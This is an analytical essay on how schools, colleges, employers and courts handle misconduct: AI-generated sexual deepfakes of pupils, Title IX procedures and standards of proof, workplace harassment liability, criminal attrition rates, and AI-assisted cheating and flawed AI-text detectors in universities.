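The boy's friends knew more than the adults did. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes messages in which he told them that his parents had taken his phone away because of an app. One friend asked whether he had admitted what it was for or only what it cost. He replied that he had admitted only the cost, which was $250. He stayed away from school the next day, and one of the girls texted her mother that his friends were now denying what they had seen.

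The police told parents that the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis but had deleted the app. The parents believed the videos were much worse. Police did not subpoena the app's maker or any social media company, so nobody could check. In January the district told families that investigators had seen no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later, police announced the harassment charge and described an inquiry into possible sexualised images of numerous juveniles. The district says the police helped write its January message.

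Radnor called the police at once, but they obtained no images. Council Rock took five days to call them, but its police still obtained some from Snapchat. Without a subpoena, which only the police could seek, Radnor's early report was less useful than it should have been.

The Louisiana case described at the start went wrong in a similar way. A deputy was at the school but, according to Hollingsworth and Brook, did not check the phone of the boy the girls accused. The principal explained her scepticism at the girl's disciplinary hearing by saying, "Kids lie a lot." She had checked again at 2 p.m. and found no pictures. About 15 minutes later the girl boarded the bus, where video shows at least six pupils passing the pictures round.

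Investigators eventually identified fake nudes of eight girls and two adults. According to Audacy's *Middle schooler generated A.I. nudes of classmates*, the sheriff's office said boys had reportedly shared them at school and on the bus. The district had proposed to exclude the girl for 89 school days. When she appealed, it wanted to keep her in the alternative school for 12 more weeks because she had missed assignments while depressed. The board overruled the district, but she remained on probation until the end of January and could not play sports or attend dances.

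Even without the images, staff could have put the accused boy on a different bus that afternoon and let the girl telephone her father, a request she says they refused. Both steps would have taken little effort and been easy to reverse if the rumour had turned out to be false.

Parents in Council Rock and Radnor say their schools also failed to provide simple help. Staff told girls who felt uncomfortable that they could use a quiet room or leave lessons early to avoid the boys, so the girls in both districts had to change their routines. One Radnor girl's mother said the male assistant principal interviewed her daughter alone. The district says it offered a counsellor and a social worker.

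### What the pupils knew

Local control is supposed to work because the people nearby see things first, and in these cases the pupils did. At Radnor, one mother said, "All the kids knew." Shared information is one of the seven conditions for informal order drawn from the field studies. At most of these schools, pupils had that information within hours, but the adults lacked it.

Whether adults found out about the images depended on a few pupils. In Council Rock, boys went to the principal, and in Lancaster somebody used the hotline. At Sixth Ward, the girls reported rumours about images they had not seen. At Radnor, boys warned the girls, but one of them also wrote that nobody should tell their parents, and the school found out only because the girls' families wrote in. Little is public about how adults found out at Beverly Vista.

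These differences affect deterrence. The earlier worked example assumed that a school had a 30% chance of catching an offender, or 5% if staff doubted that the images existed. Council Rock shows how a 30% chance is possible. Sixth Ward looks closer to 5% on the first day, when every boy denied the allegations and the principal was sceptical.

The other conditions held less well. The girls had nothing the boys needed, so power was unevenly spread. The stakes were high from the start. The harm was not confined to the group. At Sixth Ward the girls accused two pupils from other schools, and in Lancaster the images reached a chat room. Repeat dealings kept Ellickson's ranchers honest but worked against the victims here, because Radnor's boys would go on seeing their friend every day and had good reason to stay loyal to him.

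Most pupils think sharing sexual deepfakes is wrong, so disagreement about that was probably not the main obstacle. In CDT's 2024 survey, 83% of pupils agreed that sharing a sexual deepfake is as damaging to the person in it as sharing a real picture. In Thorn's survey, only 9% thought deepfakes do no harm, mostly because the images are not real. But the pupils with the best evidence are often the offender's friends, who lose the most if they enforce this norm.

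A school can make it easier for pupils to report deepfakes by allowing anonymous reports and promising not to punish pupils who come forward after receiving an image. Lancaster had anonymous reporting, which produced a tip months before any parent knew, but it failed because of how the adult responded to the tip.

School devices may offer another source of information. The Radnor boy said he was messaging his friends from one. In the 2025 CDT survey, 89% of teachers said their school monitors pupils' online activity, and nine in ten of those said the monitoring covers school-issued devices. Routine monitoring might therefore catch messages like his. But in CDT's surveys since the 2021–22 school year, between about a third and a half of pupils and parents have not said they were comfortable with such monitoring. At most schools, it would also miss anything on a private phone.

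### Conduct off campus

Parents in Radnor complained that the district kept describing the matter as off campus. The leading case on how far an American state school can punish what pupils do off campus is *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), also from Pennsylvania. One weekend, from a shop, a girl who had not made her school's top cheerleading squad posted a vulgar Snapchat message about the school and the squad. Her coaches suspended her from the junior squad for a year, and the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this violated her right to free speech.

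A 1969 rule lets schools punish speech that substantially disrupts their work or invades the rights of other pupils. The appeals court in the cheerleader's case had held that the rule does not apply to any off-campus speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that schools may still have an interest in some off-campus conduct, such as severe bullying or harassment of particular individuals and threats against staff or pupils.

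The Court also gave three reasons for caution. Parents, not schools, are normally responsible for children outside school. If a school could punish speech at any hour, a pupil might never be able to say certain things. And schools should protect unpopular opinions, because pupils need to learn to tolerate them.

None of the three gives much protection to a boy who sends round a fake nude of a classmate. He is targeting a particular person, he expresses no opinion that a school ought to protect, and his parents can't control what happens to her at school. The school would have a strong case for disciplining him if it could show that the image had affected her schooling. Even before 2021, a federal appeals court had upheld the suspension of a West Virginia girl who made a web page at home ridiculing a classmate.

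The school's power is weaker if the boy made the image at home and showed it to nobody. The Supreme Court set no precise boundary, so a cautious district lawyer could reasonably advise against a long suspension in that case. Private schools have more freedom, because the constitutional right to free speech limits only public bodies. Lancaster Country Day, for example, could rely on its own rules and its agreement with parents.

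Radnor's principal also told a family that the school had no authority over pupils' phones. That understates state schools' power to search pupils, though it is less settled how far this power extends to a phone's contents. The question made little difference in this case because the boy was at home and his parents had already taken his phone.

The off-campus argument is therefore a poor reason for a school to do nothing about an image that is upsetting a pupil in class. It also does not stop the school from helping her, since counselling, a changed timetable for the boy and a call to the police raise few free-speech questions. The Radnor parents also wanted the district to open a harassment inquiry under Title IX, but the district told them to request one themselves.

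### The cases nobody hears about

Four of these five schools handled at least part of the case badly, but these cases are weak evidence about schools in general because badly handled cases are more likely to become public. Families who feel ignored go to lawyers and reporters, and one lawyer, Faranda-Diedrich, represented parents in both Lancaster and Council Rock. A girl whose school dealt with the matter in two days has good reason to keep it private. Privacy law also stops a school from giving its side.

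Press coverage could make schools seem much worse at handling sexual deepfakes than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that schools handle 80 of every 100 incidents well and 20 badly, and that reporters hear of half the bad ones but only one in 40 of the good ones. The press would then cover 10 failures and 2 successes, so readers would see a failure rate of five in six instead of the true rate of one in five.

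Nobody knows how common each kind of school response is. Stanford's researchers thought it possible that schools tend to settle incidents internally, but also possible that few schools have had one. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* states only that some schools with an incident made missteps. The only hint of how ordinary cases end comes from the 37 teachers in the CDT survey, who described punishments but did not say whether they worked.

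Better evidence would start from a random sample of schools instead of a list of known incidents. For each allegation, including those that staff could not confirm, researchers would need to know:

- who first told an adult, and how many days passed before the school separated the pupils and informed the parents;
- whether the school called the police, and whether they searched a phone or asked a platform for data;
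- what penalty the maker received, and whether he did it again;
- whether copies resurfaced;
- whether the girl was still attending the same school three months and a year later.

The data need to include unconfirmed allegations. Illinois now collects data only on verified ones, and Sixth Ward would have had none to record at two o'clock on the afternoon of the fight. An anonymous survey of pupils in the same schools could then estimate how many incidents never reached staff.

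A study would need a large sample. If one school in ten has a case each year, there would be about 50 cases among 500 schools, and schools would have handled far fewer of them without the police. Student privacy law is another obstacle, because the details of a single case at a small school can identify the girl even without her name. State education departments could reduce that risk by pooling several years of reports before sharing them with researchers.

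## Campus and workplace misconduct procedures: fairness and self-protection

Schools have dealt with sexual deepfakes for only a few years, but American colleges have run their own sexual misconduct procedures for decades. Their record is relevant to two doubts about local control. An institution may fail to act against its own members when doing so would lose it money or harm its reputation, and staff without a court's powers may be unable to find out what happened.

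A recent case at Cornell University in New York, described in Winnipeg Free Press' *A gang rape allegation at Cornell highlights how Title IX guides campus* (2026), raised both doubts. A student known in court papers as Jane Doe reported a gang rape at a fraternity house in October 2024. Days after her first substantial interviews with campus police, the county's district attorney decided not to prosecute. Cornell continued its own investigation, interviewed 32 witnesses, and suspended or expelled some of the accused after a 12-day hearing in May 2025. Two had to write reflection essays as part of their punishment.

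One of the accused students sued, alleging that a member of the hearing panel had listened to testimony over Zoom while driving for 45 minutes. Doe filed her own suit in September 2026. Cornell then suspended fraternity parties for the rest of the academic year, and its president announced a review of the future of fraternities after a faculty vote of no confidence (Miller, 2026, *Cornell weighs future of fraternities after assault claims*). Cornell had therefore punished students when the case had little public attention, but it announced wider reforms only under public pressure.

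### When a victim can sue

Title IX, passed in 1972, bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money, which nearly all American colleges do. Two Supreme Court cases, both decided by five votes to four, established when a victim of sexual harassment can claim damages under it.

In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), a Texas teacher had a sexual relationship with a pupil. The Supreme Court held that a school district owes damages for a teacher's harassment only if an official with the power to stop it had actual notice and responded with deliberate indifference. No such official knew about the relationship, so the pupil lost.

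*Davis v. Monroe County* (1999) extended this test to harassment by other pupils. A girl in Georgia had complained for months about a boy in her class, and her school took more than three months to let her change seats. The harassment ended when the boy was charged with sexual battery, to which he pleaded guilty. The Court let her family's suit go ahead but limited when schools are liable. The harassment must be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies the victim access to education, and the school must have substantial control over the harasser and the setting. The school's response must also be clearly unreasonable, so a school that responds weakly may still avoid liability.

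The test gives a college a financial reason to avoid learning about misconduct, since a dean who never hears a rumour cannot be deliberately indifferent to it. The majority in *Gebser* accepted this because they did not want a district to pay heavy damages for misconduct it had never had a chance to correct, and they left federal agencies free to demand more of schools than the courts would.

### Changing federal rules

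The US Department of Education enforces Title IX through its Office for Civil Rights, and a college that refuses to comply can lose its federal money. The department has revised its demands under almost every new president.

| | 2011 guidance (Obama) | 2020 rule (Trump) | 2024 rule (Biden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment by fellow students | Serious enough to limit a student's education | Severe, pervasive and objectively offensive; or assault, stalking or partner violence | Severe or pervasive enough to limit a student's education |
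| Live hearing at colleges | Not required | Required, with cross-examination | Optional |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | College chooses between "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing" | More likely than not, with an exception for colleges that use the higher standard in comparable cases |
| Status | Withdrawn in 2017 | In force | Struck down in January 2025 |

The 2024 rule hardly took effect. *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books* (Modan, 2026) reports that eight courts temporarily blocked it in 2024 and two struck it down in early 2025. A federal court in Kentucky issued the decisive ruling on 9 January 2025. In a letter of 4 February, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) told schools that it would enforce the 2020 rule, and in late September 2026 it formally repealed the 2024 rule.

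Each side in this dispute says the other's rule causes one of the two failures. The National Women's Law Center (2024) argues that the 2020 rule pushed schools to ignore many incidents, and that no other kind of student misconduct requires such burdensome investigations. FIRE, a free-speech and due-process group, argues in *Crucial due process rights restored for America's college students* that the 2024 rule removed protections for the accused and made unreliable verdicts more likely.

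### Sexual deepfakes under the rule in force

According to Student Privacy Compass' *New Title IX Rule Defines Deepfakes as Sexual Harassment*, the 2024 rule counted distributing intimate images without consent as harassment, including images altered or generated with AI.

The 2020 rule has no such clause. Its definition treats a single sexual assault as enough, and the Defense of Freedom Institute (2025) notes that the definition follows the Supreme Court's case law. A fake image is not an assault, so it usually has to be severe, pervasive and objectively offensive, and to deny the victim equal access to education. Suppose a student makes a fake nude of a woman in his seminar and shows it to two friends. His conduct is offensive and arguably severe, but hard to call pervasive. If he posts the image in a group chat of 200 students and she stops going to lectures, his conduct probably meets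 the definition. If he keeps making and sending such images, it may also count as stalking, which the rule defines as repeated acts that would frighten or seriously distress a reasonable person.

The conduct must also occur within the college's programme or activities, so an image that circulates on private phones off campus may fall outside the rule. If it does, the college must dismiss the Title IX complaint, but it can still punish the student under its own code. For many sexual deepfakes, federal rules therefore permit but do not require a college to act.

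### Fewer federal investigations

Enforcement has fallen sharply since January 2025. *Trump's Education Department Scaled Back Investigations Into Discrimination and Sexual Assault* (Smith Richards and Cohen, 2026) draws on records that the news organisation ProPublica sued to obtain. The Office for Civil Rights opened about 100 investigations of all kinds a month from January 2025 to July 2026, down from 310 a month in 2024. It received more than 200 complaints about how schools and colleges had handled sexual violence, investigated 29 of them, and found fault once, with a school district. It typically opened at least 60 such investigations a year in earlier years, about three times the recent rate.

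The government has closed seven of the office's 12 regional branches, according to Cohen and Smith Richards (2026) in *Senators Demand Investigation Into Trump Administration's Diminished Oversight of Campus Sexual Assaults*. In 2025 the office reached 177 agreements with schools and colleges to correct violations, down from 518 in 2024, and K-12 Dive (2026) found that none of those made after the inauguration concerned sexual harassment or assault in schools. None of the seven Title IX cases the office resolved in the first half of 2026 concerned sexual violence, according to The Pregnant Scholar (2026).

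A regulator can reasonably reject many complaints, and a low count does not show that colleges have behaved worse. But colleges now have little reason to fear the harsher sanctions at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. A victim whose college ignores her can still sue, but she must meet the demanding test in *Gebser* and *Davis*.

### How few victims reach a finding

Surveys show that much sexual misconduct never reaches a college's procedure. The Association of American Universities (AAU) surveyed students at 33 universities in 2019, and Campus Safety's *AAU Releases Results from 2019 Sexual Assault and Misconduct Survey* reports that most victims did not contact any office that could help them. Ten of those universities repeated the survey in 2024 with essentially the same questions. *Report on the 2024 Higher Education Sexual Misconduct and Awareness Survey* (Cantor,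 Fisher and colleagues, 2024) found that 18.9% of undergraduate women had experienced sexual contact by force, or while unable to consent, since they enrolled, down 6.8 percentage points from 2019. Only 23.4% of invited students took part, and victims may have been more or less likely than others to respond.

Among people who had experienced this, 30% of women and 15.4% of men contacted a programme or resource. Just over half of the women who contacted nobody said one reason was that they could handle it themselves, and 47.2% thought the incident was not serious enough. Most people who sought help went to a counsellor. About 15% went to campus police and 7% to local police. While 41% found the help of little or no use, a third found it very useful.

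Most reports to a college do not lead to a finding against anyone. According to the Winnipeg Free Press, Cornell received 1,216 Title IX complaints from 2018 to 2024 and found an accused person responsible in 4% of them, or about 49. It suspended 14 people and expelled or dismissed seven, about one removal for every 58 complaints.

The 4% doesn't measure how often Cornell protected somebody, because many complainants drop the case when they find the process too demanding, and others want only support or an informal settlement. In a settlement, the accused may agree to avoid the complainant's classes or move to another university, often with no mark on his record. That can suit a victim who wants to get on with her degree, but the next university doesn't learn about the complaint. Bernstein's diamond club, by contrast, warned other exchanges about defaulters.

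The federal rules' effect on reporting is also hard to measure. Complaints at Cornell fell from 205 in 2019 to 98 in 2020, the year the stricter rule arrived and the pandemic emptied campuses. Critics blame the prospect of cross-examination for the drop. But by 2024 complaints had recovered to 166, even though the 2020 rule still applied at Cornell because an injunction had blocked its replacement. The pandemic therefore probably explains much of the drop, though complaints were still below their 2019 level.

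Congress passed a law in 2022 that should have produced better national figures by now. It requires the Department of Education to survey students at colleges across the country, but Blake (2026), in *Why Federal Data on Campus Sexual Assault Is Still Missing*, reported in October that the data were still not available.

### Accused students and cross-examination

Hundreds of accused students have sued their colleges since 2011, many arguing that officials worried about the federal government had decided against them without a fair hearing.

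The most influential ruling is *Doe v. Baum* (2018). A woman at the University of Michigan said that a male student had sex with her when she was too drunk to consent, and he denied it. The university's investigator interviewed 23 witnesses and recommended a decision in his favour. After two private meetings, a three-member appeals panel reversed the decision without questioning either student, because it found her account more credible. He withdrew 13.5 credits short of his degree to avoid possible expulsion. The federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee held that a public university that has to choose between two accounts must let the accused student or his representative cross-examine the accuser before a neutral decision-maker.

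Courts disagree about how far the right to cross-examination extends. In *Haidak v. University of Massachusetts* (2019), another federal appeals court held that a panel can question the accuser itself, provided it does so properly. The constitutional right to due process binds only public universities, but the 2020 rule also required cross-examination at private ones such as Cornell.

Cross-examination matters most where the only evidence is what two people remember. A sexual deepfake usually leaves a file, and the panel doesn't have to decide whether the woman in it consented to sex. The harder task is establishing who made it. The panel can do that from messages and witnesses, as it would for any other breach of the rules, but a college can't compel an app company to hand over its records. The likely mistake is to punish a student who only received or forwarded an image as if he had made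 it.

### What a higher standard of proof costs

The 2020 rule lets colleges choose how sure a panel must be. "More likely than not" means over 50%, and "clear and convincing" evidence is often put at around 75%. To illustrate the choice, suppose a panel holds 100 hearings and its estimates are accurate, so that 60% of the students it considers 60% likely to be responsible really are.

| Panel's estimate | Cases | Student did it | Student did not |
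|---|---|---|---|
| 30% likely | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 60% likely | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 90% likely | 50 | 45 | 5 |

At a threshold of 51%, the panel finds against the 80 students in the lower two rows. Of these, 63 are responsible and 17 are innocent, and the panel misses 6 other students who are responsible. At 75%, it finds against only the 50 students in the bottom row, of whom 45 are responsible and 5 are innocent, and it misses 24. The higher threshold spares 12 more innocent students but clears 18 more responsible ones. A criminal court that required 95% certainty would convict none of these students.

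Which threshold is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If a wrongful finding is W times as bad as a missed one, the panel should find against a student whenever the probability p satisfies

p/(1−p) > W.

A threshold of 51% suits somebody who thinks wrongly punishing a person and wrongly clearing one are about equally bad, and 75% suits somebody who thinks wrongly punishing is three times as bad. The threshold could reasonably vary with the penalty. Expulsion can end a career, so a college might demand more certainty before expelling a student than before moving him to another hall of residence. The 2020 rule does not allow this, because a college must choose one standard for all its sexual harassment cases.

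The numbers in the table are guesses, and research does little to improve them. *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports* (2015) combined seven studies and estimated that about 5% of reports to police were confirmed as false. This doesn't measure the share of accused students who are innocent, because it leaves out false reports that nobody could confirm. Weak cases may also drop out before a hearing, and both students may be honest but disagree about whether she consented.

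The example also assumes that the panel's estimates are sound. A panel member who is driving during the testimony will make mistakes both for and against the accused, whatever the standard of proof. Better evidence reduces both wrongful and missed findings, so investigators' skill may matter more than the standard of proof that the two sides argue about.

### Grievance procedures at work

Employers have been writing harassment procedures for longer than colleges have, and researchers have measured the effects. Four days after *Gebser*, the Supreme Court decided two cases about supervisors who harass their staff, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The Court held that an employer is normally responsible, but can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures.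 The employer cannot use this defence if the supervisor sacked or demoted the worker.

A company therefore has a legal incentive to have a complaints procedure, whether or not the procedure helps anyone. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, the sociologists Dobbin and Kalev (2019) tested whether such procedures help. Harassment drives women out of their jobs, so the share of managers who are women should rise after a company introduces a programme that reduces harassment and fall after it introduces one that backfires. According to Harvard's (2019) summary of the study, they matched survey data on harassment programmes at 805 companies from 1971 to 2002 with the companies' annual staffing returns to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

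The share of women in management fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, but rose after they trained managers to recognise harassment and step in on the victim's side. Training for all employees, which tends to treat them as suspects, could make matters worse. Programmes also worked better in companies that already had more women managers, who were less likely than men to react badly to complaints.

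Dobbin and Kalev's explanation is retaliation. According to Dobbin, about half of discrimination and harassment complaints lead to retaliation, while the people accused are rarely transferred or dismissed. Workers who complain end up with worse careers and health than workers who suffer similar harassment and say nothing. Confidentiality clauses can also stop a victim from learning that others have accused the same man. A woman who has seen a colleague suffer for complaining may sensibly keep quiet, and her silence then helps her employer's defence in court.

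The evidence is limited because the number of women managers is an indirect measure of harassment, and a company may adopt a procedure because it already has a problem that is driving women away. The data also end in 2002. Other research is less bleak. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* concluded that spending more on procedures was unlikely to change discrimination much in either direction, and cited work in which most US Postal Service employees were satisfied with theirs. Still, none of this research supports the common assumption that a written procedure by itself protects workers. The findings on managers suggest that an employer worried about sexual deepfakes would do better to spend the money on training supervisors to intervene when they hear that staff are passing an image around.

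### When a worker makes a deepfake of a colleague

An employer's liability for harassment between colleagues depends on whether it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act reasonably, as a victims' lawyer explains in Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026). If a manager keeps hearing staff joke about a fake nude of a colleague who has not complained, the employer may already be liable, because a reasonable employer would have looked into it. A college in the same position could not be liable under *Gebser* until an official with authority to act actually knew about the harassment. The workplace test therefore gives employers a reason to investigate rumours.

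Lawyers at Jackson Lewis advise that a deepfake image a worker makes off duty or on a personal device can still create liability, particularly if it affects the workplace. The EEOC warned in a fact sheet for small businesses that sharing such images may amount to harassment, according to HRO Today. It is not settled whether an employer is automatically liable when an employee makes one, HR Dive notes, but an employer takes a legal risk if it fails to investigate a complaint about a co-worker's deepfake.

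The clearest warning to employers comes from Los Angeles, where police officers passed round a photograph of a half-naked woman who resembled a captain, Lillian Carranza. She asked the department to tell staff that the woman was not her. A message to all staff would have cost almost nothing, but the department refused. A jury awarded her $4 million, and a California appeal court upheld the award in 2025. Kelley and Asghar call the image AI-generated in *Deepfakes in the Workplace*, but according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and Workplace Harassment*, the appeal court did not decide that point. The photograph was also circulating in 2018, before such tools were common. The picture's origin made little difference to Carranza's working life.

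Two lawsuits from December 2025 involve AI more clearly, though their allegations remain unproven. Collin Pearson, a Washington State Patrol trooper, alleges that colleagues made and circulated an AI video of him kissing another trooper to ridicule his sexual orientation. Bree Smith Friedrichs, a television meteorologist in Nashville, alleges that her station failed to deal with threatening, anonymous sexual deepfakes of her and with people who used her likeness to defraud viewers.

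The station is in a harder position than the patrol because it can't discipline an anonymous stranger as the patrol can discipline a trooper. It can only support its employee, warn viewers and report the matter to platforms and police. The employer's duty works best when offender and victim belong to the same institution, which is the kind of misuse that local control already suits.

Criminal law and institutional liability can also apply to the same incident. In Baltimore, a high school athletic director faked a recording of the school's principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. He took a plea deal and received four months in jail, and the principal settled a separate negligence and defamation suit against school officials.

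### Criminal courts miss most cases too

Supporters of local control can reply that criminal courts are no better at catching sexual offenders, and the research largely supports them. *A Systematic Review of Sexual Assault Case Attrition in the United States* (Hoffman, Patton and Greeson, 2024) combined 36 sets of American data. *For every 100 rapes or attempted rapes reported to police by women*, from the Wellesley Centers for Women, describes a study of reports in several American jurisdictions. BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, tracked reports there, and *Intimate partner rape* cites police figures for England and Wales. The table compares these findings with Cornell's record.

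| Cases | Share | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|
| 288,066 American cases | 8.3% on average | Conviction |
| 2,887 reports by American women and girls over 12 | 6% | Guilty finding, mostly by plea bargain |
| Adult sexual assaults reported in New South Wales | 6% | Proven charge |
| 70,330 rapes recorded in England and Wales, 2021–22 | 3.2% | Charge |
| 1,216 Title IX complaints at Cornell, 2018–2024 | 4% | Finding of responsibility |

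The rows are only roughly comparable. Conviction rates in the American review ranged from 1.9% to 40.3% depending on which cases a study included, and most of the review's data predate the mid-2010s. Cornell's complaints include harassment that no prosecutor would take up.

Low reporting rates make the totals much smaller. Of 1,000 women students who have experienced sexual contact by force or while unable to consent, about 300 would contact any programme on the 2024 survey's figures, and about 21 of those would go to local police. At an 8.3% conviction rate, those 21 reports would produce about two convictions, or five or six if every report to campus police also became a criminal case. In the 2019 AAU survey, about a fifth of the victims who contacted a programme went to the Title IX office. At that rate, 60 of the 300 would go there, producing two or three findings at Cornell's 4%. Each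 system would therefore produce fewer than one conviction or finding per hundred victims.

Criminal law seems especially ill suited to harassment between acquaintances. Wegerstad and Andersson (2025), in *Real Sexual Harassment*, followed 215 reports of sexual molestation, a broad offence in Swedish law, and found that police cleared 9%. Police cleared more cases when the suspect was a stranger, the attack was physical and it happened in public. A sexual deepfake of a fellow student has none of these features. But it leaves digital evidence that an assault does not, and South Korean police solved 80% of recorded deepfake cases in their first crackdown. Prosecutors may therefore do better with sexual deepfakes than their record on assault suggests, at least where police investigate.

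A college can also help a victim without reaching a finding. Under the 2020 rule it must offer her supportive measures, such as a different room, a changed timetable or an order that neither student contact the other, whether or not she files a formal complaint. These measures require no hearing or standard of proof, but they must not punish the accused student or burden him unreasonably. A college can put them in place on the day she reports an image and leave the police to find out who made it.

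## AI cheating and fabricated work in universities and professions

Campus sexual misconduct can lead to both a college hearing and a criminal trial, but cheating rarely involves the police. In England, companies that sell essays to students have been committing a crime since 2022, but universities deal with the students themselves. Prosecutors seldom pursue lawyers who carelessly cite cases that don't exist. Universities, courts, journals and software projects therefore show what local control can do with almost no support from criminal law. A judge who fines a lawyer over a false filing counts as local control here because she is enforcing her court's rules on someone who appears before her, much as Bernstein's diamond club enforced its rules on its dealers.

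### Honour codes before AI

Under a traditional honour code, students pledge not to cheat, sit unsupervised exams, run the disciplinary hearings and promise to report one another. McCabe and Trevino (1993), in *Academic Dishonesty*, surveyed 6,096 students at 31 American institutions, 14 of which had such codes. Students cheated less where there was a code, where they expected cheats to be reported, where penalties were heavier and where their peers cheated less. According to Schulman's *Cheating Themselves*, the behaviour of other students had the most influence.

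McCabe later surveyed more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses. *Academic integrity on college campuses* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) reports that 23% of students at colleges with traditional codes admitted to serious cheating on a test or exam in the past year, against 45% at colleges without them. The gap was narrower for written assignments, with a quarter to a third less cheating at colleges with codes. Codes were therefore already less effective against cheating on the kind of work that AI now does best.

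A 1999 survey of teachers suggests that students at colleges with codes did cheat less, rather than just being less willing to admit it. Kansas State University's *Faculty Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* found that 28% of teachers at colleges with codes had seen a student copy from another during a test without the other student's knowledge, compared with 46% elsewhere. The difference could also arise because honest students choose colleges with codes, which is harder to rule out. Some researchers also credit the discussion around a code more than the code itself.

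Students reporting each other probably explains little of the codes' effect. In Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report*, 30% of students at colleges with codes said they would report someone who cheated in a major exam, compared with 13% elsewhere. Only 6% said they would report a friend, compared with 2% elsewhere. Codes seem to have worked mainly by making cheating look unusual, so students who cheated could not tell themselves that everyone did it.

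That impression can fade while the written rule stays the same. Stanford Magazine's *Honor, Then and Now* (2012) compares surveys taken under Stanford's honor code in 1961, 1976 and 2003. The share of students who would report cheating fell from 26% to 8%, then rose to 35%. The share who had seen cheating in an exam more than once rose from 11% to 41%, then fell to 20%. The surveys differed in their questions and response rates, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

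Many larger universities adopted a milder version. The University of Maryland's modified code dates from 1991. Santa Clara University's *Do Honor Codes Work?* describes the Maryland code's penalty, a grade of XF. The X shows that the student failed for dishonesty, and the student can have it removed by completing a seminar. This resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons.

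### Why the codes lost their hold

AI weakened this system in two ways. First, it made cheating hard to see. Students in an exam hall can see a neighbour copying, but nobody sees a student paste an essay question into a chatbot at home. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, 88% of 1,041 British undergraduates had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of them used it for help such as explaining concepts, and 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. A student who hears only the 88% figure may conclude that nearly everyone cheats. If McCabe and Trevino were right about the influence of peers, that belief will lead to more cheating.

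The second is that students and teachers do not agree on what counts as cheating. Shared disapproval was one of the seven conditions for informal order, and it was weakening long before AI. Schulman notes that the share of students who admitted working together when the teacher had forbidden it rose from 11% in 1963 to 49% in 1993. Williams and colleagues asked students and staff at one American university to rate offences from 1 (not cheating at all) to 5. Students rated unpermitted help on an assignment 3.03 and staff rated it 3.75, one of the widest gaps in the survey. Help from a chatbot falls into this disputed category, and the rules on it often differ between courses, so a student may be required to use AI in one course and charged with misconduct for the same use in another.

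In the same survey, 74% of teaching staff believed that students had recently cheated in their classes, but only 18% of those who suspected cheating had reported it to anyone else on campus.

In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised online exams in five psychology modules, under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, missed 94% of the AI answers and marked them about half a grade band higher than real students' answers. Under the earlier formula for keeping a norm, if the chance of discovery falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the largest temptation a person will resist falls by nine-tenths.

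### Detectors and wrongly accused students

Many universities turned to AI-text detectors, which estimate from patterns in the wording whether a machine wrote a text. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers and 88 essays by American schoolchildren. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the non-native speakers' essays as machine-written, and almost none of the schoolchildren's. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording, which is common in second-language writing, as a sign of AI.

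Newer detectors make fewer such mistakes, and their sellers advertise very low error rates. But when most students are honest, even a low error rate can make a substantial share of flags false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the detector catches 80 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, 9 of its 89 flags are false, or about one in ten. If it wrongly flags 5%, 45 of its 125 flags are false, or more than a third. At Liang's 61%, almost nine flags in ten would be false. Even with a 1% error rate, a student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, assuming errors are independent.

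Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them involving AI, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. It dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigation. Some students waited months for a decision while the university withheld their results. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

Two American court rulings suggest that schools need more than a detector's score to punish a student for using AI. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to make Hingham High School change the grade of a pupil it had punished for using AI. Besides a detector's result, the school had records showing that he had spent 52 minutes on the project while classmates spent hours, and his notes cited books that do not exist. In January 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record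 of a student it had punished largely because of a detector's score. Any teacher can check whether a cited book exists, but students cannot check a detector's score and lecturers cannot explain it.

### Proven cases and the return of the exam hall

In 2025 the Guardian obtained records from 131 British universities. They had proved AI misconduct against 5.1 of every 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 a year earlier, and partial figures suggested about 7.5 for 2024–25. Since 18% of students had put AI text directly into their work, the 2024–25 rate is about one proven case for every 24 such students. Some of them will have had permission, so the gap between misuse and proven cases is smaller than that ratio implies, but it is still wide. More than a quarter of the universities did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category.

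Over four years, proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000, but the total including AI cases hardly changed, at 20.3. Students may have moved from copying to chatbots, or misconduct panels may have been able to handle only a limited number of cases.

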